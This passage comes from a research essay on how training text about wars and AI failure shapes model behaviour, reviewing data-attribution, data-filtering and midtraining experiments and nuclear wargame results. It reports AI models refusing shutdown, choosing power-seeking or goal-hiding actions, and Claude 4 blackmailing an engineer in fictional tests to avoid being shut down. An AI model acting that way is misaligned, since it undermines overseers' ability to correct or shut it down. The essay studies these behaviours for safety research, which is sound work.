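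That test favours TrackStar, which chooses passages by estimating nearly what the test measures. The retraining results in *Elucidating the Design Space* are more convincing. Removing every document labelled as stating one of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 percentage points. Removing the documents BM25 selected lowered it by 15 points, and removing those selected by three gradient-based methods lowered it even more. The documents that most affected accuracy were largely not the ones a human reader would have picked.

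### Facts, procedures and diffuse expectations

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to estimate how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included one with the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero.

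The mathematical answers depended on documents that showed a method. Documents explaining how to calculate the slope of a line, in code or equations, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even when the numbers differed. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as they would by chance.

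The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues accept that the models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample, but think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also did not study the effects of fine-tuning or test reasoning outside mathematics.

If their result extends to strategy, a text that describes no wars could still make a model's advice more warlike. When asked how many crises since 1945 ended in war, a model may depend on documents that give the figure, but when advising a president it may use a way of reasoning learned from strategists, such as checking whether a threat is credible and then finding a way to make it more credible. Counting how the cases in a corpus ended would miss that influence.

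Fiction may also influence a model's answers. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the refusal. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a computer named Hal is sorry that the crew must leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. When a model launches a nuclear strike in a wargame, novels could likewise have influenced it more than strategic theory did.

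Grosse and colleagues also found that passages had little influence unless the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A history that describes a crisis in chronological order might therefore affect a model's predictions more than one that starts with the resulting war and then covers its causes. Nobody seems to have tested this on histories.

Unlike a fact, a general expectation may not be traceable to any particular document, even though it comes entirely from the training documents. Suppose a model has trained on a million similar accounts of ceasefires, 700,000 of which end in collapse, and has learned that proportion. Deleting one account of a collapse would lower the model's estimate from 70% to 69.99997%. No retraining experiment could detect that change, and a list of the ten most influential accounts would be almost arbitrary. Deleting half the accounts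 of collapses, however, would have a visible effect, lowering the estimate to 54%.

### Scoring groups of documents

To study escalation this way, researchers could give a model a crisis and two possible answers, one escalating and one de-escalating. The quantity to explain would be the log-odds,

*f* = log *P*(escalate) − log *P*(de-escalate)

A document that makes the model more likely to write about crises at all may raise both probabilities, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that effect. Sindlinger and colleagues also contrasted a right sentence with a wrong one, and without this contrast the method did not work well for two of their four grammatical patterns. In *Elucidating the Design Space*, a related change from log probability to log-odds helped all three gradient-based methods find more influential documents. Removing the documents they found lowered accuracy by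 15 to 32 points more than it had before the change.

Researchers would then add up the influence of every document in each group. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model initially gives escalation a 60% chance and de-escalation 40%, so the log-odds of escalation are about 0.41. Each group's sum is its estimated contribution to those log-odds.

| Group | Tokens | Summed influence | Influence per billion tokens | Predicted chance of escalation without the group |
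|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy scholarship | 0.5 billion | +0.10 | +0.20 | 58% |
| News | 40 billion | +0.40 | +0.01 | 50% |
| Fiction | 20 billion | −0.10 | −0.005 | 62% |
| Writing about games | 2 billion | +0.20 | +0.10 | 55% |

Here, strategy scholarship has by far the strongest effect per token, but news has four times its total effect, so news is the main place to look for why this model escalates. The effect per token matters more when a developer is choosing midtraining data, because another billion tokens of strategy scholarship would raise the chance of escalation to about 65%, while another billion tokens of news would barely change it.

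Adding up scores works best for small changes. In the ceasefire example, adding up the scores for half the accounts of collapses gives a predicted estimate of 59% after their removal, but the true figure is 54%. Each score measures the effect of deleting one account while all the others remain, but each remaining account matters more as others are removed.

The sums also require scores that keep their original size. TrackStar's equal-length gradients are useful for ranking passages, but adding up the resulting scores would not predict a change in log-odds. A random sample might also contain too little of the rarest group. In a trillion-token corpus, the half-billion tokens of strategy scholarship would supply only about 2,500 of 5 million sampled documents of equal length, so researchers would need to sample that group more heavily.

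The two answers should be similar in length and style, and researchers should repeat the test with several wordings. Otherwise, a group could score highly just because its documents are written in a style similar to one of the answers. Random groups of the same size would show how large a sum can arise by chance. Even then, a large sum would only predict the effect of retraining, so changing the data and retraining is a stronger test. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is what attribution adds to decisions about training data, and such an explanation could at least show which group is worth testing by retraining.

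### A full chain of evidence

No study appears to have traced escalation through all these steps, but *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) did something similar for political propaganda. It combined a search of training data, a training experiment and tests of commercial models, but did not use influence functions.

Researchers searched about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for five-word sequences that also appeared in Chinese state material. That material consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, overlapped substantially with the state material. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share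 ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a search by web address would have missed most of them.

Waight and colleagues could not search the training data of commercial models, so they looked for signs of memorisation. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

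For the training experiment, the researchers chose Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on government-scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same instruction training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese questions about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. This comparison is the best part of the design because it separates the effect of the scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese or more news.

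To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language the question had used. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese version 53% of the time, close to chance. When language models did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet's answers to 88% for Claude Opus's, although Claude Opus judged both sets, including its own. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in its own language relative to English.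 The researchers found these patterns again in newer models.

Each piece of evidence has a weakness. Chinese writing may be more favourable to China even without state control, which could explain some of the difference between languages. In the training experiment, the propaganda came last, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. Nobody has a commercial model trained without state media to compare with the existing ones. The argument is still persuasive because no other single explanation fits all the results as well.

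Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mainly in one country. Strategy scholarship fits these conditions poorly because it is a small literature, its authors disagree with each other and use different wording, and much of it is in English, where other text can outweigh it. Its effect could therefore be much weaker than that of Chinese state media, and harder to detect.

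Commercial models are also harder to test because strategy scholarship has no separate language. League and Dawson cite the *Nature* study as a reason to run wargames in several languages, while noting that it does not directly address strategic decisions. Tests for the influence of strategy scholarship might vary genre instead. Researchers could describe the same crisis, with identical facts and options, once in the style of a strategic studies journal and once as a local news report. More escalation in the journal version would fit the hypothesis, although the formal style might also change how the model interpreted its task.

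## Changing the training mix and comparing the models

A journal-style prompt and a newspaper-style prompt differ in several ways. Researchers can avoid that problem by training two models, one with a certain kind of writing and one without it, and giving both the same prompt. Tice and colleagues did this for writing about AI, much of which is failure literature. People who study AI safety write mainly about systems that deceive their users, seek power or resist shutdown, and many novels feature computers that kill people.

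### Four versions of one model

The main experiment compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining). One model trained on unfiltered text, and another on the same text with documents about AI removed. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens at each stage. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

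They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning it would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or otherwise act against the wishes of the people in charge. In one question, for example, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety. For each of these matched questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations, such as news stories, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them, so they test whether what a model learned carries over to new situations.

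The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices. It also includes models that received the added documents only during midtraining, or only during the final billion tokens of training that followed midtraining.

| Training text | Matched questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
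| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad behaviour added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good behaviour added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

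A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered base model did only slightly better than chance. Removing the writing about AI from the training data lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the others. This comparison is the experiment's most relevant one for the failure hypothesis, because the removed text was already in the training data and people had written it for their own purposes.

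### Why the good stories did more

Adding examples of good behaviour throughout training lowered the rate from 45% to 9%, while adding the same amount of bad behaviour raised it only to 51%. The stories about bad behaviour made no difference on the held-out questions.

The proportion of good and bad stories can't explain this by itself. If a model chose misaligned actions exactly as often as they occurred in the relevant text, lowering the rate from 45% to 9% would take about four added good stories for every existing story. Adding four bad stories for every existing one instead would have raised the rate to 89%.

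Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good stories show an AI considering the misaligned action and deciding against it. A model trained on filtered text is never exposed to such a decision. This may explain why adding good stories had a larger effect than removing the existing writing. It explains the small effect of the bad stories less well, because they were also supposed to explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

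Half a billion tokens of bad stories in midtraining raised the rate by 22 points, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. Ten times as many tokens in pretraining, followed by the same half-billion in midtraining, raised it by only 6 points. The 22-point rise contradicts another possible explanation, that the web already contained so many stories of dangerous AI that more of them added little, whereas stories of an AI behaving well under pressure were rare.

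The timing of the text therefore mattered a great deal, and nobody has explained why. The model that received bad stories throughout became much less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of bad stories in its training text had not changed. Each model was trained only once, so this drop could be due to chance.

### What survived post-training

All the models went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and then a stage that taught them to prefer better answers to worse ones. After this training, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to 4. It was 10 points when the prompt told the model it was an AI assistant, so the lasting effect of the existing writing depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

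After post-training, the unfiltered model's rate was 35%. The model that had received bad stories throughout training ended lower, at 27%, and the models that had received them late ended higher, at about 45%. Despite these different final rates, post-training lowered the rate by 23 to 28 points for all three models with bad stories, compared with only 10 for the unfiltered model. The models that received bad stories late may have ended higher because those stories had raised the base models' rates much more.

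An experiment with abusive language showed a similar pattern. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model, each twice, on cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for its abuse. On one set of prompts, the base model's answers scored 41.4 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the training mix had no 4chan text and 49.5 when it had 10%. Preference training then lowered the score to 38.9 for the model trained without 4chan text and to 27.5 for the model trained with it.

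Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more abuse forms a clearer internal representation of it, which later training can then suppress. The size of the benefit depended on the method, and fine-tuning on example conversations brought the two versions to almost the same score (39.3 and 37.6). Adding much more than 10% to 15% of 4chan text also reduced the benefit. Because the researchers kept the amount of clean text constant, the versions with 4chan text trained on more text overall.

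Failure literature could work the same way, making a base model more inclined to escalate but also easier to correct. However, post-training can only correct habits that it penalises. People who compare a model's answers have many chances to reject insults but probably very few to reject inflated estimates of the risk of war, so those estimates could survive post-training that removes the insults.

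### What the filter removed and what the questions tested

The researchers made the filter broad so that it would catch all 230 examples of hostile machines and other non-human minds in a sample they had labelled by hand. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. Many of these were technical, and "machine learning" was among the terms that most often triggered the filter. It also caught a news report about a robot that looks for land mines. The researchers replaced the removed documents by repeating others from the rest of the corpus.

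The filtered model therefore lost neutral writing about AI along with the accounts of failure. It may also have learned a vaguer concept of an AI, since its answers to personality questions were closer to chance than the other models'. The fall from 45% to 31% shows the effect of removing the whole subject, and the share due to removing the accounts of failure is unknown.

Thousands of the added documents described situations like those in each matched question, so training on them came close to teaching the model the answers. The held-out questions are a better test, but the same model wrote them in the same format. The effect was much smaller when the researchers instead added classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. Much of the text in a novel is about other things, and the companion's situation in a story like Huckleberry Finn has little in common with designing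 a successor. This suggests that, in an experiment on war, training a model on accounts of a peacefully settled fishing dispute might not change its advice in a nuclear crisis.

Choosing between two lettered answers is also a poor measure of how a model would act. The misaligned options are obvious to a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The small models' answers showed an inclination, and the models might have behaved differently during a long task. The inclination was fairly narrow, as the added stories barely changed broad personality traits such as openness.

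The published margins of error, mostly one or two points, cover variation in the wording and the order of the options, but not variation between training runs. A drop from 45% to 9% is far too large to be explained by differences between runs, but the 4-point gap left by the filter after post-training could easily be chance.

### From an AI's conduct to the outcome of a crisis

The models in this experiment answered as if they were characters in the stories. The questions identified them as AI systems, and the added documents described what AI systems do, so a model could copy the behaviour described. To put the chance of war at 20%, a model instead has to generalise from many events involving other people, and the results from the AI stories don't show whether 1% more text would change that estimate.

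The results are a better guide to the actions a model recommends than to its forecasts. A model that advises a president in a wargame is also playing a role, and memoirs, histories and books on strategy describe how advisers behave when troops start to move.

Tice and colleagues also wrote stories about a different character, a virtuous being with a made-up name, and then told the model that it was this being. This model chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on unfiltered text. But its training text had been through the AI filter, which lowers the rate of misaligned actions by itself, so the stories may have contributed little.

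Editing the training text can also change what a model expects of other people. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early saved versions of two OLMo 2 models, edited the next portion of the training text and resumed training. The models had been better at working out which person a pronoun referred to when the pronoun's gender matched the stereotype for that person's job. The researchers swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned those jobs, and the gap shrank in both models. This bias is closer to an expectation about the world, and the edit changed very little else in the documents.

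Removing facts was harder. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in that portion that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, the models still learned many of the facts. To prevent this, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the text.

Equal changes in the text can also have unequal effects on a model. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on verbs that can take two word orders, as in "donated a book to the library" and the less usual "donated the library a book". Making the usual order three times as frequent raised the model's preference score for that order by 0.73, while doing the same for the unusual order lowered the score by only 0.29. These are averages over five runs, and the score hardly changed in a control.

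Text that reinforced an existing habit had the larger effect in that experiment, but in the AI experiment the larger effect came from text that went against one. Neither result is a safe guide to whether adding text about wars would change a model more than removing it.

### Pretraining on medicine alone

The most drastic change to a training mix is to use text from only one discipline. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of 89 billion tokens, nearly all of it scientific papers and abstracts on medicine and related subjects. They trained three kinds of small model on this corpus, and the same three kinds on equal amounts of text from each of two general web collections.

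All nine models then completed prompts about patients in pain. The researchers measured whether mentioning a patient's ethnicity, sex or age changed how likely a model was to name particular drugs. When the patient was elderly, the medical models tended to become less likely to name opioids, and the general models more likely. For Asian patients, the medical models leaned towards more pain medication and the general models towards fewer opioids. The training text evidently affected the prescriptions, but so did the kind of model, since models trained on the same text often differed.

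These results provide little evidence about whether medical writing makes a model more likely to predict illness. Each score compares the same model's outputs on two prompts, so a general tendency to predict illness would largely cancel out, as in the tests of cognitive biases. The score also counts how many drugs became more or less likely but doesn't measure by how much.

In another test in the same study, the models continued the openings of Wikipedia articles about people, and a program classified the results as positive, neutral or negative. Where the researchers varied ethnicity, the medical models' continuations were generally more neutral than the originals. This suggests that training on papers about disease did not make the models write negatively about people in general, but the result may not apply to descriptions of patients, which are very different from Wikipedia biographies.

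Researchers could test the hypothesis on models like these with little extra work. They could give each model descriptions of patients with known diagnoses, in the proportions a clinic sees, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the harmless diagnosis and the serious one. The models have only 124 to 179 million parameters, so researchers might need a larger model for the descriptions to have much effect.

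### Adding text late

Adding documents in midtraining is far cheaper than pretraining a new model, and several groups tried it in 2026. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a developer's written account of how its models should behave. Differences in these documents could give two models different values even when their later fine-tuning was identical. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) also had some success with documents and stories about good conduct.

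Other results suggest that the effects may not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction samples, the advantage was gone. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the original gap may be due more to the amount of text than to its form.

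Adding more text can also weaken its effect. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used midtraining documents to teach models that harmful behaviour belonged only in a specially labelled setting. Later training on harmful advice had less effect on the models' behaviour outside that setting. In a model with 120 billion parameters, 10 million tokens of these documents did little, 300 million worked best, and 1.8 billion worked less well. The method failed in a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results in one with 550 billion.

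O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, with too many documents, the examples of bad behaviour may begin to outweigh the statements that restrict it. If so, histories that describe a war at length to warn against it could have the same effect. But this is only one possible reason for the decline, and an experiment with one model and one amount of text can't show how failure literature affects models in general.

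### An experiment on crises and wars

An experiment on international relations could use four versions of the same training mix, all with the same number of tokens:

| Version | What the researchers change |
|---|---|
| Natural mix | Nothing |
| Failures removed | They replace expert accounts of crises that became wars with neutral writing on international relations |
| Resolved crises added | They replace some ordinary web text with expert accounts of crises that ended without war |
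| Matched control | They replace the same web text with the neutral writing |

The neutral writing could cover subjects such as trade law, the history of embassies or United Nations procedures, but it needs to be as learned and formal as the accounts of crises. Then, if the model with resolved crises recommends less force than the matched control, extra expert prose can't be the reason. The control is also the right comparison for the model without the failures, because both train on the neutral writing but only the control trains on accounts of the wars.

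Published statistics on how often crises lead to war should stay in every version. Otherwise, the researchers could not separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the statistics. Influence estimates could help them choose which groups of documents to replace, and people would have to check a sample of those choices.

There may not be enough good writing about crises that ended peacefully. If the accounts of failure came to 500 million tokens, the researchers would need another 500 million about peaceful endings. The catalogues of international crises and near crises contain about 600 cases. Even if every one had ended peacefully, each would need more than 800,000 tokens of text, the length of several long books.

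Invented crises could fill the gap. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, generating 500 million tokens would cost about $250, though checking them would cost much more. Invented crises would also allow a cleaner comparison. The researchers could write each account up to its turning point, give it two alternative endings, a war and a settlement, and then train separate models on the two sets. As with the swapped pronouns, nearly everything else would be the same. The people who write these accounts should not see the test questions.

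Each model should answer questions before and after identical post-training. The researchers could test forecasts by disguising real disputes, keeping the true proportion of disputes that died down, and comparing the models' probabilities with the outcomes. They could test choices with open-ended games as well as menus of options, with and without orders to win, as League and Dawson propose. A few questions about patients and aircraft would show whether any change extends beyond war.

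### How many scenarios and how many models

Suppose the matched control recommends force in 20% of scenarios and the researchers want to be able to detect a rate of 25% in another version. The number of scenarios they need for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 20% and 25%, *n* is about 1,090. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500.

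The scenarios have to be independent. If the answers to ten rewordings of one border incident have a correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as the answers to two separate incidents. The 76 escalation scenarios in the newest nuclear benchmark would therefore be far too few, however many ways its developers varied them. The catalogue of 1,881 militarised confrontations could supply enough. Giving all the models the same scenarios would reduce the number needed, because some of the chance variation would cancel out when the models are compared.

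Testing more scenarios can't make up for training too few models. With 1,090 scenarios and one model of each kind, researchers could show that those two models differ, but the difference might come from randomness in training. If the escalation rate typically varied by 3 points between runs on the same text (an invented figure), reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about seven training runs for each version.

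Tice and colleagues put a full training run of that size at about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $35,000. Seven runs of all four versions would take about 560,000 hours and cost about $980,000. Midtraining accounts for about an eleventh of the tokens, so starting each run from the same pretrained model would cut the cost to about $3,200 per run. Seven midtraining runs of every version except the one without failures would cost about $67,000.

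That version is the exception because midtraining cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining. Testing the effect of the existing literature requires pretraining from scratch, perhaps with smaller models. Li and colleagues needed less than 200 chip-hours for each of their toxicity runs, but a model that small may not be able to follow a complicated crisis. It would be sensible to run the versions that need less compute first, and to do full pretraining only if the endings of the stories turn out to matter.

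Researchers could also test several changes in one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports ten experiments done in a single run on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training text, and the researchers found almost no interference between them. Combining changes to writing on war, medicine, accidents and fraud would be riskier, because if accounts of failure taught a model to expect trouble everywhere, a change in the aviation text would also affect its forecasts of war.

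### Which results would count

The hypothesis would gain strong support if models trained without the accounts of war were less likely than the matched control to predict war and recommend force, and if the difference remained after post-training. Their forecasts should also be closer to the real outcomes, because removing the accounts could make a model underestimate war instead of overestimating it.

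If adding resolved crises had a large effect but removing the wars had none, researchers would have found a remedy but not the cause. The same distinction applies to the results on AI stories. The drop from 45% to 9% shows that new text can make a model behave better, but only the smaller drop from 45% to 31% helps show whether the existing text had made it worse.

A model trained without the books about wars might also predict fewer wars but still recommend the same threats, which would suggest that it had learned its idea of how governments act from other texts. It might even recommend more force. That would support the scholars who say that people study wars to prevent them, since the model would have learned restraint from the removed books.

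A result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence if the margin of error were 10 points wide. The experiment would count against the hypothesis only if it ruled out any effect large enough to matter, say more than 2 points, in both forecasts and choices.

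## What post-training, prompts and added evidence change

What a model learned from books about war hardly matters to most users if post-training or a company's own prompt removes the resulting skew. Post-training shrank the gap between Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to 4. But a tendency that has disappeared from a model's answers may still be in the model, and more training or an unusual prompt might bring it back.

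### Do pretrained tendencies come back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-trained models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further, and call this property elasticity. They compare a model's training datasets to two springs joined end to end. A larger dataset is like a stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same pull. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, their theory predicts that a little further training would damage the model's fit to the post-training data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

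Ji and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their theory, which treats a model as if it had learned all its data at once. In practice, post-training comes last, and text seen late in training had an unusually large effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the training text, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

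In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned base models on example answers and saved a version after each third of the data. They then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones, and vice versa. Imitating an earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B and a set of general instructions, the average penalty was 0.159 for going back one step and 0.202 for going forward. Other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Later versions had already been through the earlier stage, which might make the earlier answers easy to reproduce regardless of pretraining.

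The other experiment is harder to dismiss. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models trained on the most positive or safe examples scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lowest. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. Scores fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared when the negative or unsafe examples came first, so it isn't just a result of bad behaviour being easier to teach.

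This evidence comes from film reviews and safe answers, so it may not apply to forecasts. If it does, a defence ministry that fine-tuned a model on its old war plans could bring back pessimistic forecasts that post-training had suppressed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, suggests that the examples furthest from a model's current predictions contribute most to this kind of reversal.

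### Human feedback and restraint

People who rate a model's answers tend to reward those that seem harmless. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne suggests that this taught GPT-5.2 to value avoiding escalation for its own sake, even in a game where restraint leads to defeat. On this view, training on human feedback produces what Payne calls "conditional pacifists", models that have a high threshold for violence but can cross it when they face certain defeat.

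GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the description. In a typical open-ended game, its most escalatory move rated 175 on Payne's scale, which is nuclear posturing. With a deadline, its most escalatory move rated 900, which is beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Even then, GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets.

If training on human feedback restrains models, a model without it should escalate more. GPT-4-Base, the only base model in Rivera and colleagues' games, fits this prediction in its nuclear use, but its overall escalation score in the neutral scenario was slightly below GPT-3.5's. Claude Sonnet 4, like GPT-5.2, was trained on human feedback, yet it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of Payne's games, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2. Human feedback may be able to restrain a model, but it doesn't always do so.

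Post-training could also create a skew. GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents' moves were 43 points too low on average, while Gemini's were 55 points too high and Claude's were nearly unbiased. If human feedback caused GPT-5.2's error, it made the model too optimistic about its rivals as well as more reluctant to attack them. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training made Llama models more optimistic, which suggests that this is possible. A fair test would have the base and post-trained versions of the same open model play Payne's games, with worked examples in the prompt to help the base model follow the rules.

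### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Anthropic's researchers met a similar problem when Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than accidentally rewarding the behaviour. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. They think Claude fell back on its pretraining and continued the prompt as a dramatic story, probably drawing on science fiction.

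One result supporting this explanation is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if the safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. The link to science fiction is a guess, because the researchers did not trace the behaviour to any documents. Still, wargames may expose a similar gap in safety training, since very few ordinary chats involve a nuclear ultimatum.

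Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, though these didn't resemble the tests at all. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit.

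The researchers also trained base models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results offer some support for adding accounts of crises that ended well. They suggest that such accounts should explain why leaders held back, and that the lesson might carry over to other kinds of crises. But in the first test of the stories, the comparison model got no extra training in their place, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional training rather than the stories' content. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which features of the stories matter.

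As in Tice and colleagues' experiment, though, the stories changed conduct but not forecasts. Training a model on a thousand invented crises that all end peacefully might make it a more restrained adviser but a worse forecaster.

### Telling a model to de-escalate

A user who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with little safety training. They ran ten games with each of several changes. Some added text to the prompt, each under about 50 words, and others lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words.

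| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to plan while limiting unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The ten unmodified games contained about six nuclear actions in total, and the ten with the de-escalation request contained none. Escalation still grew over the 14 days. On the last day the average score was 6.5 with the request and 11.1 without it.

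By asking for de-escalation strategies, the researchers told the model what result they wanted. The request worked, which shows that a short instruction can override what the model would otherwise do. The underlying tendency may still be strong, and it might return as soon as someone leaves the instruction out.

The temperature results are more revealing because changing the temperature doesn't tell the model how to behave. The escalation score fell by nearly half at a temperature near zero, where a model almost always picks the most likely next word. Much of the escalation must therefore have come from less likely choices, perhaps because one unlikely attack provoked retaliation for the rest of the game. This counts against a strong pretrained tendency towards war, which a low temperature should have brought out, at least in this small model.

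A useful addition would be to ask the model, in equally mild words, to think about escalation strategies. If this raised the score as easily as the de-escalation request lowered it, the model would have little tendency either way. If it raised the score much more easily, the de-escalation request was probably masking a skew.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested one model with ten games per change, which is weak support for that conclusion, especially as they didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. They do point out that escalation is sometimes the right choice.

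### Asking for the base rate, or stating it

One obvious way to correct a model's forecasts is to make it start from the base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 variations on a plain prompt, using four older models and 100 questions. Asking for the historical frequency of similar events before the details of the case improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the analysis. Typical scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the gain was small, and it was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which should do much the same thing, worsened the score by 0.025 to 0.030. Combining the better prompts did not reliably improve the score.

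The base-rate prompt also lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%. But it relies on the model's own estimate of the base rate. If a model has learned from expert writing that most border incidents lead to war, it may start from that wrong rate, even if the rest of its reasoning is careful.

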